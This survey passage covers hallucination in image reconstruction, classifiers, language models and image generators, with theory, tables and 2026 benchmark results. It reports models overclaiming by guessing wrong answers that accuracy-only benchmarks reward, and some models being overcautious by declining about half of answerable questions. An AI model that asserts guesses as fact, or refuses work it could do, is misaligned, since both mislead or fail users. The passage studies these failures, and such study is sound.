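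*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, May 2026) extended this work. The earlier theorem gave a sufficient condition for such a transfer of details. The new one gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient when a method's outputs are realistic and consistent with the measurements. It also covers scanners whose measurements are not a linear function of the image, and methods that return several possible images, as diffusion models do.

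The central idea is the feasible set, which contains every realistic image that could have produced a given measurement, allowing for noise. In the two-pixel example, suppose only $(5, 5)$ and $(8, 2)$ are realistic. They are about 4.2 apart, so a network that outputs one of them is wrong by 4.2 for a patient whose true image is the other. The midpoint, $(6.5, 3.5)$, limits the error to 2.1 for both patients, but it isn't realistic. Requiring every output to look realistic can therefore double the worst error.

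The largest such distance over all measurements is the worst-case kernel size. Iagaru and colleagues proved that a method whose outputs are realistic and consistent cannot transfer a detail larger than this. They also proved that very stable methods cannot avoid transferring some small details, and neither can consistent methods whose possible outputs for one measurement lie close together.

Unlike the tests in the previous section, their algorithms can estimate these limits for a given scan without the true image. The researchers tried them on handwritten digits, MRI scans and satellite pictures. The estimates depend on the collection of realistic images. If it lacks a rare condition, the estimated feasible set will be too small, and the limit on hallucinations may be too low for patients with that condition.

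Iagaru and colleagues also cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning reconstruction method for MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. The study is closer to typical use than any worst-case search. However, not every new artefact is a convincing false detail, and taking fewer measurements can itself cause artefacts.

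### A network that exists but that no algorithm can compute

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. So if a problem has a stable solution, a stable network for it exists. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) asked why training still produces unstable ones. They answered in part that for some problems no algorithm can compute the stable and accurate network.

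They studied networks that should solve a standard classical problem, such as finding the $x$ that minimises

$$\lambda \|x\|_1 + \|Ax - y\|_2^2$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $x$. A computer can't store most real numbers exactly, so the training data contain ever closer approximations of $A$ and of each sample $y$. The $n$-th approximation has an error of at most $2^{-n}$.

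A toy problem shows how this can defeat every algorithm. Find the $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the smallest $|x_1| + |x_2|$ such that

$$a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 = 0.003$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both close to 1. If $a_1$ is slightly larger, the answer is close to $(0.003, 0)$. If $a_2$ is slightly larger, it is close to $(0, 0.003)$. If both equal 1, any point on the line between the two is correct.

In that last case, an algorithm must answer after reading only finitely many digits. Those digits are also consistent with $a_1$ being slightly larger or slightly smaller than $a_2$. The answers for these two possibilities are about 0.0042 apart, so any output is wrong by about 0.0021 or more for one of them. The algorithm therefore can't guarantee an error of at most 0.001, although it can easily guarantee one of at most 0.01. A random choice between the two answers would be right half the time.

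Yet a correct network exists in every case. For this one equation, it only has to output a fixed pair of numbers, so anyone who knew which coefficient was larger could write down the network. An algorithm has to obtain that knowledge from the data, which a proof that the network exists does not need to do.

The full theorem concerns accuracy to $K$ digits, meaning an error of at most $10^{-K}$. For every whole number $K$ of at least 3, there is a class of problems for which all of the following hold at once, as Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, sets out in lecture slides:

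| Accuracy | Can an algorithm compute the network? |
| --- | --- |
| $K$ digits | No. Even a randomised algorithm can't guarantee success with a probability above 1/2. |
| $K - 1$ digits | Yes, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough. |
| $K - 2$ digits | Yes, with only $L$ pieces of training data, where $L$ can be any whole number from 1 up. |

These problems are well-conditioned, so standard measures do not indicate numerical difficulty. More training data here can simply mean finer approximations of the same samples, so the middle row is partly about precision.

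Colbrook and colleagues tested LISTA, a trained network modelled on a classical algorithm, and FIRENET, their own design, on problems of this sort with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples.

| $K$ | Error allowed for $K$ digits | LISTA error | FIRENET error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3000 | 0.2598 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

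Neither network ever reached $K$ digits of accuracy, but both reached $K - 1$. The inputs were accurate to about one part in a billion, and the errors were almost the same with inputs accurate to only one part in a thousand.

How much this matters depends on $K$. Few doctors will care that no algorithm can guarantee the tenth digit of a scan's pixel values if the first two are correct. The theorem shows that proving a good network exists is not enough to explain what training produces, but it does not show that the computed networks are unstable. The researchers built each class of problems to have this limit on accuracy, and the theorem does not show that reconstructing an ordinary MRI scan belongs to such a class with a small $K$.

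Colbrook and colleagues connect their theorem to the 18th problem on the mathematician Steve Smale's list of problems for the 21st century, which he compiled at Vladimir Arnold's request. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) quote the problem in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* as "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" The theorem is at most a partial answer. It holds even for an idealised machine that can solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no ordinary computer can do. This suggests that the obstacle is inexact input, not a lack of computing power. In the University of Cambridge's public statement about the work, *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI*, the researchers add that not all AI is inherently flawed.

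*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) reports that, for one kind of shallow network, no training algorithm can always find the weights that minimise the loss. But very different weights can give almost the same function, and the paper notes that its theorem does not prevent an algorithm from approximating the function itself.

### FIRENET and the conditions for stability

The lower bound suggests a way out. If no two images in the relevant class look different while having almost the same measurements, a method can be accurate and stable on all of them. Colbrook and colleagues used a known condition of this kind, the robust null space property. For images that are sparse, meaning that a few wavelet patterns at each scale describe them, it implies

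$$\|x - x'\|_2 \le C \, \|A(x - x')\|_2$$

for a constant $C$. If $C = 5$ and the measurement gap is 0.01, two sparse images can differ by at most 0.05. The pair that forced a Lipschitz constant of 80, with a distance of 1, can't occur. Colbrook and colleagues also proved that certain random choices of MRI frequencies satisfy the condition with high probability, provided that the scan takes enough measurements.

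Under this condition, their algorithm produces a Fast Iterative Restarted Network, or FIRENET. Its layers carry out the steps of a classical optimisation method, which restarts at intervals to speed up convergence. The algorithm builds the network from the measurement table and the expected sparsity, so the guarantee does not depend on a collection of training scans. For a network $\phi_n$ whose number of layers is proportional to $n$,

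$$\|\phi_n(y) - x\|_2 \lesssim \delta + e^{-n}$$

where $\delta$ limits the noise plus the image's distance from being sparse, and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. Doubling $n$ from 5 to 10 reduces the second term from 0.0067 to 0.000045, but no number of layers removes the first.

*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* describes a search for harmful perturbations like the one that had severely distorted AUTOMAP's images. The researchers tuned the search much harder against FIRENET, but FIRENET's error never grew beyond roughly the size of the perturbation. This result is weaker evidence than the proof. FIRENET could also repair a distorted AUTOMAP image when it received that image as an extra input.

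For comparison, they trained two U-Nets on pictures of ellipses, one of them with noisy measurements. The noise made that network stable against worst-case perturbations but less accurate on details that had not appeared in training, one of which it nearly erased.

FIRENET's guarantee has a similar gap, because it limits the total error and a lesion smaller than this limit can still vanish. The guarantee also assumes that images are sparse. Real images are only approximately sparse, and whatever does not fit the assumption adds to $\delta$. Classical methods rely on the same assumption, and Gottschling and colleagues write that deep learning has overtaken them in accuracy, so FIRENET probably gives up some accuracy in exchange for its guarantee. The researchers themselves say the best balance between stability and accuracy remains largely an open problem.

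### Classifiers of a fixed size

The kernel argument doesn't explain adversarial examples in classifiers, because a classifier has no scanner that discards information. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves a different result for ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. It assumes a fixed architecture, meaning that engineers choose the number of layers and neurons before training and don't adapt them to the data.

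The theorem states that for infinitely many classification tasks, and with enough randomly drawn examples, the following are all very likely. Some network of the chosen size labels every training and test example correctly. But every network of that size, however it is trained, mislabels inputs near some of these examples. A single, arbitrarily small perturbation of at most two input values is enough to cause errors on several examples at once. Some network of a different size correctly labels all the examples and every input in a small region around each.

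The proof uses a feature that predicts the label well but is unstable. As a simplified case, suppose the first input's range is divided into a thousand narrow stripes, and the correct label alternates from one stripe to the next. The second input is 0.001 for one label and 0 for the other. A small ReLU network has too few bends to follow the stripes, but it can use the second input to be right every time. Changing the second input by 0.001 then reverses the network's answer, although the stripe and the correct label stay the same. A larger network could follow the stripes without using the second input.

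This resembles the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had found in photographs. Thesing and colleagues call such features false structures. They imagine someone learning the foreign word for "fire truck" from pictures in which every fire truck appears with a small blue line. The learner might reasonably conclude that the word means "blue line". They conjecture that deep learning generally picks up false structures, and they accept that mathematics alone can't prove it.

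The theorem's conditions are hard to meet with the networks in use. An earlier version, which Thesing and colleagues quote, applies to specially chosen training sets with at least

$$r \ge 3 (N_1 + 1)(N_2 + 1) \cdots (N_{L-1} + 1)$$

examples, where $N_j$ is the number of neurons in hidden layer $j$. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this is about 30,600 examples, fewer than the 60,000 in the standard set of handwritten digits. For 20 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, it is about $3 \times 10^{60}$, far more than anyone could ever collect. The 2021 version allows randomly drawn examples, but it raises the product to the power 3/2 and leaves the constant unspecified. Large networks may be unstable for similar reasons, but this theorem does not prove it.

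Bastounis and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training can't remove the instability, since their result covers every network of the given size. This is true for the tasks in the theorem and doesn't conflict with the partial success on photographs reported by Mądry and colleagues, who also found that robust networks had to be larger. The stable network in the theorem is only modestly stable. The radius of the guaranteed region around each example shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples, so doubling the training and test sets reduces it to a sixteenth.

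### What the proofs leave open about language models

None of these results proves that a language model must make false statements or change its answer when a user rewords a question. The kernel argument requires a known measurement process that gives nearly the same data for different images, and the digits theorem concerns the numerical error of a solution to an optimisation problem. A question about a person's date of birth involves neither a measurement process of that kind nor an optimisation problem. The classifier theorem covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of numerical inputs and two possible labels, on tasks built for the proof.

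The conflict between accuracy and stability has a loose parallel in language models. Adding the word "not" to a question changes very little of the text but should often reverse the answer, so an accurate model has to be sensitive to some small changes. But this doesn't explain why a model would also react to a harmless change of wording. *Why language models hallucinate* uses a different argument to prove results about false statements, connecting a language model's errors to the simpler task of deciding whether a given answer is valid.

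## From 2020: false statements in generated text

Language models can also produce convincing but false details. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made an early count of such errors in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They had four neural networks summarise 500 BBC news articles in one sentence each. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One network's summary called him Nigel Goldsmith, the leader of a different party, and stated that he had won the election itself.

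Three trained annotators marked any words that the article did not support. The table counts a fault only if all three marked at least one word in common.

| Writer of the summary | Misstates the article | Adds to the article | Either fault | Supported by the article, or true anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PTGEN | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
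| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not checked |

The summaries in the journalists' row were the introductory sentences of the articles, which often contain facts that the rest of the text leaves out. The networks had trained on about 204,000 pairs of article text and introductory sentence, so they learned to write summaries that usually contain information missing from the text. A journalist can add a fact from background knowledge, but a network adds whatever is likely to appear in such a sentence.

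The annotators then checked the networks' faulty summaries against Wikipedia and Google. For BertS2S, the best of the four, all three annotators judged only about 11% of these summaries to be true. The real share may be a little higher, because one dissenting annotator was enough to exclude a summary. Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' additions were true.

The usual automatic score for summaries, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the journalist's version. Its correlation with faithfulness to the article was low, at most 0.20. The correlation was 0.43 for a classifier that estimates whether the article implies the summary. Using this classifier to choose among the four networks' summaries of each article raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S alone.

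### Errors against a source and errors against the world

A generated statement can be true even if its source does not support it. One network in the study correctly wrote that the London election was in 2016, although the article never mentions the year. A summary can also be faithful but false, if it repeats a mistake in the article. Which kind of error matters depends on the task. A summary of a contract should not add even true information. A question about someone's date of birth comes with no source, so only the truth of the answer matters. A chatbot that searches the web can make both kinds of error, by relying on an inaccurate page or by misreporting an accurate one.

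Some theoretical work uses a different definition. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

### From writing to judging

Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues argued in *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) that false statements in the training text are only one cause of false output, and that removing them all would not solve the problem. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Their proof concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Companies then train the resulting base model further (post-training),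 partly to reduce its errors.

The proof compares generating text with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Every plausible statement belongs either to a set $V$ of valid statements or to a set $E$ of false ones, and the proof assumes that the training text comes only from $V$. The model outputs each statement $x$ with probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and its error rate is the total probability of the statements in $E$.

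For the judging task, draw half of the test statements from the source of the training text and half at random from $E$. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if $\hat{p}(x)$ is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The two error rates then satisfy

$$\text{err}_{\text{writing}} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{judging}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

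Here $\delta$ is the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training distribution above it.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at each kind of misjudgement. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$, but the statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. So it adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error.

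Suppose the judge rejects true statements that make up 20% of the training text, and $\delta$ is zero. Then statements below the threshold must also make up 20% of the model's output. At most $|V|$ of these statements are true, and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output. The rest of that 20% must be false.

Suppose, for example, that true text states the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often, and the model has learned 800 of them. It spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 200 people. There are 364,000 false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each statement about the 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 true statements are a fifth of the valid half of the test,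 so the judging error is 10%. By the formula, the writing error is at least $20\% - 0.3\%$, or 19.7%. The actual error is 19.9%, since a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The result depends on $\delta$ being small. Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training text. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower this average, so training tends to close the gap. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration that concerns the probabilities the model assigns to texts, not the confidence it reports to a user.

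### Facts that appear only once

Judging whether text is correct is easy when there is a pattern to learn, so base models seldom make spelling mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only those in its training text. A method from Alan Turing gives an estimate of the share of facts that the model has missed.

Suppose that of ten birthday notices, four are about Ann, four about Bob, one about Cleo and one about Dan. If we remove one at random and treat it as new, it is about someone absent from the other nine only if it is Cleo's or Dan's, which has a probability of 20%. The share of notices about people who appear exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the next notice will be about someone new.

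Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that for facts without a pattern, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. They summarise it by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That is a rounded version for very large datasets. With $\delta = 0$ and a million examples, the formula guarantees an error of only about 8%, and with 100 million, 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can come close to this minimum, so no much stronger bound of this kind is possible.

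Some false statements don't involve one-off facts. Web pages, CVs and other papers usually mention an academic paper many times, yet invented references have been a prominent failure of language models. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Models can also miscount letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which hides the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote out the letters one by one and correctly counted one D.

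### Whether false statements are unavoidable

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had already proved a simpler version of the bound, without questions or the option of answering "I don't know". The bound depends on the model being calibrated. If the model in the birthday example answered "I don't know" for the 200 people whose birthdays it had not learned, it would make no false statements, but 20% of its output would be a sentence that never occurs in its training text. That would raise $\delta$ to 20%, and the formula would no longer guarantee any errors.

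So a model can avoid false statements, but pretraining tends to produce models that make them. The bound still applies to the remaining one-off facts even if many examples of "I don't know" are added to the training text. Post-training can break the link because the model no longer has to match the distribution of the training text. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, reproduced in *Why language models hallucinate*, GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less well calibrated after it.

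In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim that no model can avoid hallucinating if people use it as a general problem solver. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth function" that gives the right output for every input.

Such proofs use a diagonal argument. They number all possible models and questions, then define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question also has to differ from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong infinitely often. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as a corollary that a model cannot eliminate its hallucinations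 by internal means such as step-by-step reasoning, and concludes that outside aids like document search and human checks are indispensable.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the proofs that hallucinations are inevitable but disputes their practical importance, because infinitely many questions can still make up a tiny share of those users ask. Suppose half of all questions asked are one word long, a quarter are two words long, and so on. A model that fails on every question longer than 20 words fails on infinitely many possible questions, but on only about one in a million of the questions users ask.

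The other reply is that a system can abstain. *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates in the ordinary sense, but under the definition used by Xu and colleagues, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the ground truth function gives an answer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the definition. No system can answer every question correctly, but a system can avoid asserting falsehoods by leaving some questions unanswered.

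A program that only looks up answers in a database can avoid false statements because its range of outputs is so limited. *Why language models hallucinate* cites proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. Missing part of the valid range resembles mode collapse in image generators.

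### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models for the fact that models don't abstain more often. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is certain to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 40 if it abstains when unsure. If it always guesses, it scores an average of 52 but also gives an average of 48 wrong answers.

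Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests of language models and found that only WildBench, which scores replies to real users' messages, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's scoring guide seems to rate a fair answer with factual errors above "I don't know".

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
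| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini's ordinary accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. The lower half of the table shows that GPT-5-mini scored lower because it guessed less often. When the instructions encouraged guessing, it guessed almost as often as o4-mini and got slightly more answers right.

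The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold that the examiner chooses. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, the expected score for answering is

$$c - (1 - c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is zero when $c = t$, so answering improves the expected score only if $c$ is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would then have an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ for answering, so it should abstain. If wrong answers lost no points, its expected score would be $+0.6$ and it should answer.

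Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues further propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing so in the established tests that developers already care about rather than in separate hallucination tests. Without a stated penalty, there is no indication of how cautious a model should be, and different users would want different thresholds for answering.

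They tested stated penalties on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

This is good evidence that current models are overconfident and that common tests favour guessing, but weaker evidence that the tests cause the overconfidence. Establishing that would require training otherwise identical models towards differently scored tests and comparing how often they hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot a question, so a model that behaves well under stated penalties may still guess too much in ordinary use.

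### Detecting errors through disagreement

When a model lacks a fact, it may give a different answer each time it is asked. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this variation to flag doubtful answers without knowing the right ones. They were looking for confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug sometimes answers "KRASG12C", which is right, and sometimes "KRASG12D", which is wrong.

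The method first samples several answers to the same question, ten in the main experiments. Another model then groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k P(C_k) \ln P(C_k)$$

where $P(C_k)$ is the probability of group $k$. In the simplest version, this is just the share of sampled answers in the group. If all ten answers mean the same, $H$ is 0. If they split 5, 3 and 2 over three meanings, it is about 1.03. Counting wordings instead of meanings would be misleading, because ten differently phrased versions of "Paris" would have an entropy of 2.30 and look very uncertain.

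Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of model and task, including trivia, biology questions and arithmetic problems. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. The models were from 2023 and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

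Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can mention different facts without contradicting each other. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. On these 150 claims, the method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

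Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a common misconception in the training text leads to the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the entropy is 0, as it is for a fact the model has learned well. The method can also report uncertainty when the answers are compatible. In one case, some answers gave the year a television service launched and others gave the full date, and the method put them in different groups.

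The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many errors are consistent in newer models. Their check took less computation and used two answers from the same model. The model compared them, and the program kept the first if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

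| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for the first three models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Without the check, Opus 4.5 already declined about a third of the questions, which may have included many where its answers would have varied. Most of the remaining errors had passed a comparison between two separate attempts, and sampling more answers would probably catch only some of them.

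The check also discarded 3 to 13 percentage points of right answers. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore have a reason not to use it, even though it improved every model's score when a wrong answer lost one point. Kalai and colleagues report that the check helped all four models at every stated penalty, including zero. But at zero they changed the procedure to pick the better of the two answers and never abstain, so the zero-penalty result does not show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

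### Hallucination and abstention rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because tests treat "I don't know" differently. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a set of about 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when the model declines to answer. This is equivalent to the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report from February 2026, uses the same scoring under the name "net score".

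Scores on the index have risen quickly. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43, according to Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals combined. This differs from how often a model is wrong overall because it excludes the questions the model answers correctly. The company's accuracy and index figures are enough to calculate the rest of this table to within a few points.

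| Model, 2026 | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, spring | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, April | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April but ranked below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the index because it rarely declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its hallucination rate was much higher because it answered more questions correctly and so had fewer left to decline. The share of answers that are wrong matters more to someone who relies on them. The hallucination rate is more useful for judging whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly, but a low rate doesn't make a model useful. The lowest rate in September, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B's, and that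 is a very small model.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) counts refusals as a separate category. Two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave descriptions that matched the facts for 38.8% of the questions. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and declined the other 31.2%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and almost never declined. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were too cautious, each declining about half of the questions.

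*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that do not exist, so declining is the right response and any description is a hallucination. Among six small open models, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what an invented term meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their apparent reliability came from a general tendency to abstain.

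Progress has been slower on invented software packages. Language models that write code sometimes call for packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under those names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports on about 40,000 responses from each of five models. The share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59% in 2024. None of the five is among the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

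GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names but the lowest share of responses containing one, at 2.15%, because it refused 31.5% of the prompts and a refusal counts as a response without an invented name. If none of its refusals mentioned a package, about 3.1% of its answers contained an invented name. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of responses containing one among the five models, at 3.39%.

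## From 2022: generated images that do not match the request

Text-to-image generators can produce a convincing picture that doesn't show what the user asked for, much as language models can produce convincing statements that are false. FID can't detect this because it doesn't take the prompt into account. A prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, but one such as "a red cube on two blue cubes" specifies a few details that anyone can check by looking.

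### How a prompt steers the image

A text encoder, which is a separate network, first turns the prompt into numbers $c$. These numbers then guide the image network in the same way as a class label:

$$\hat{v} = v(x_t, t) + s\,\left[v(x_t, t, c) - v(x_t, t)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the network's prediction for the noisy image $x_t$ at time $t$, with or without $c$, and $s$ is the guidance scale. If the network predicts 0.2 for a pixel without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7 gives a guided prediction of 0.9.

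The image network can't respond to anything that the encoder leaves out of $c$. Many image generators in 2022 relied on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a caption, and training makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the image. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, used this similarity to guide the images it generated.

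An encoder that only added up one list of numbers per word would produce the same sum for "a red cube and a blue ball" as for "a blue cube and a red ball". CLIP does receive word order, but only as an auxiliary input that later layers might outweigh, as Conwell and Ullman (2022) point out in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. Its training also does little to encourage the use of word order, since two captions with the same words in a different order seldom compete for the same image.

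Image generators probably drew the wrong number of objects because captions rarely include how many objects a photograph contains. They probably got written text wrong because tokens don't show how words are spelled, which is also why language models miscount letters.

### A test of simple relations

Conwell and Ullman tested DALL-E 2 on 15 relations, eight physical (such as "in", "on" and "under") and seven between agents (such as "pushing" and "helping"). For each relation, they drew five random pairs from a list of six objects and six agents, which gave prompts like "a teacup under a cylinder". They took the first 18 images for each of the 75 prompts, and 169 people each looked at ten of these sets and selected every image that matched its prompt.

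On average, people accepted 22% of the images (95% confidence interval 18% to 27%). The rate was 17% for physical relations and 28% for relations between agents. The researchers suspect the 28% is too high, because someone who sees two robots touching may decide that one could be helping the other.

"Touching" had the highest acceptance rate of any relation, averaging 42%, but the rate varied widely between prompts. People accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 could also draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. This suggests that many of its successes came from scenes that are common in the training images, rather than from a general ability to depict the relation. The random pairing produced some very odd scenes, so 22% is not an estimate of how often DALL-E 2 satisfied ordinary requests.

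### Checking images automatically

Asking 169 people is slow, and by 2023 there were thousands of generators to compare. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaced the people with an object detector, a network that finds objects in an image and draws a box around each. Its 553 prompts follow fixed templates in six tasks: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours.

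For every prompt, the detector checks that the image contains the right kinds of object. To check a count, the program compares the number of boxes with the number in the prompt. To check a position, it compares the centres of the boxes, which must be a minimum distance apart. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to match the object to a colour name. An image counts as correct only if it passes every check, and the final score is the average over the six tasks.

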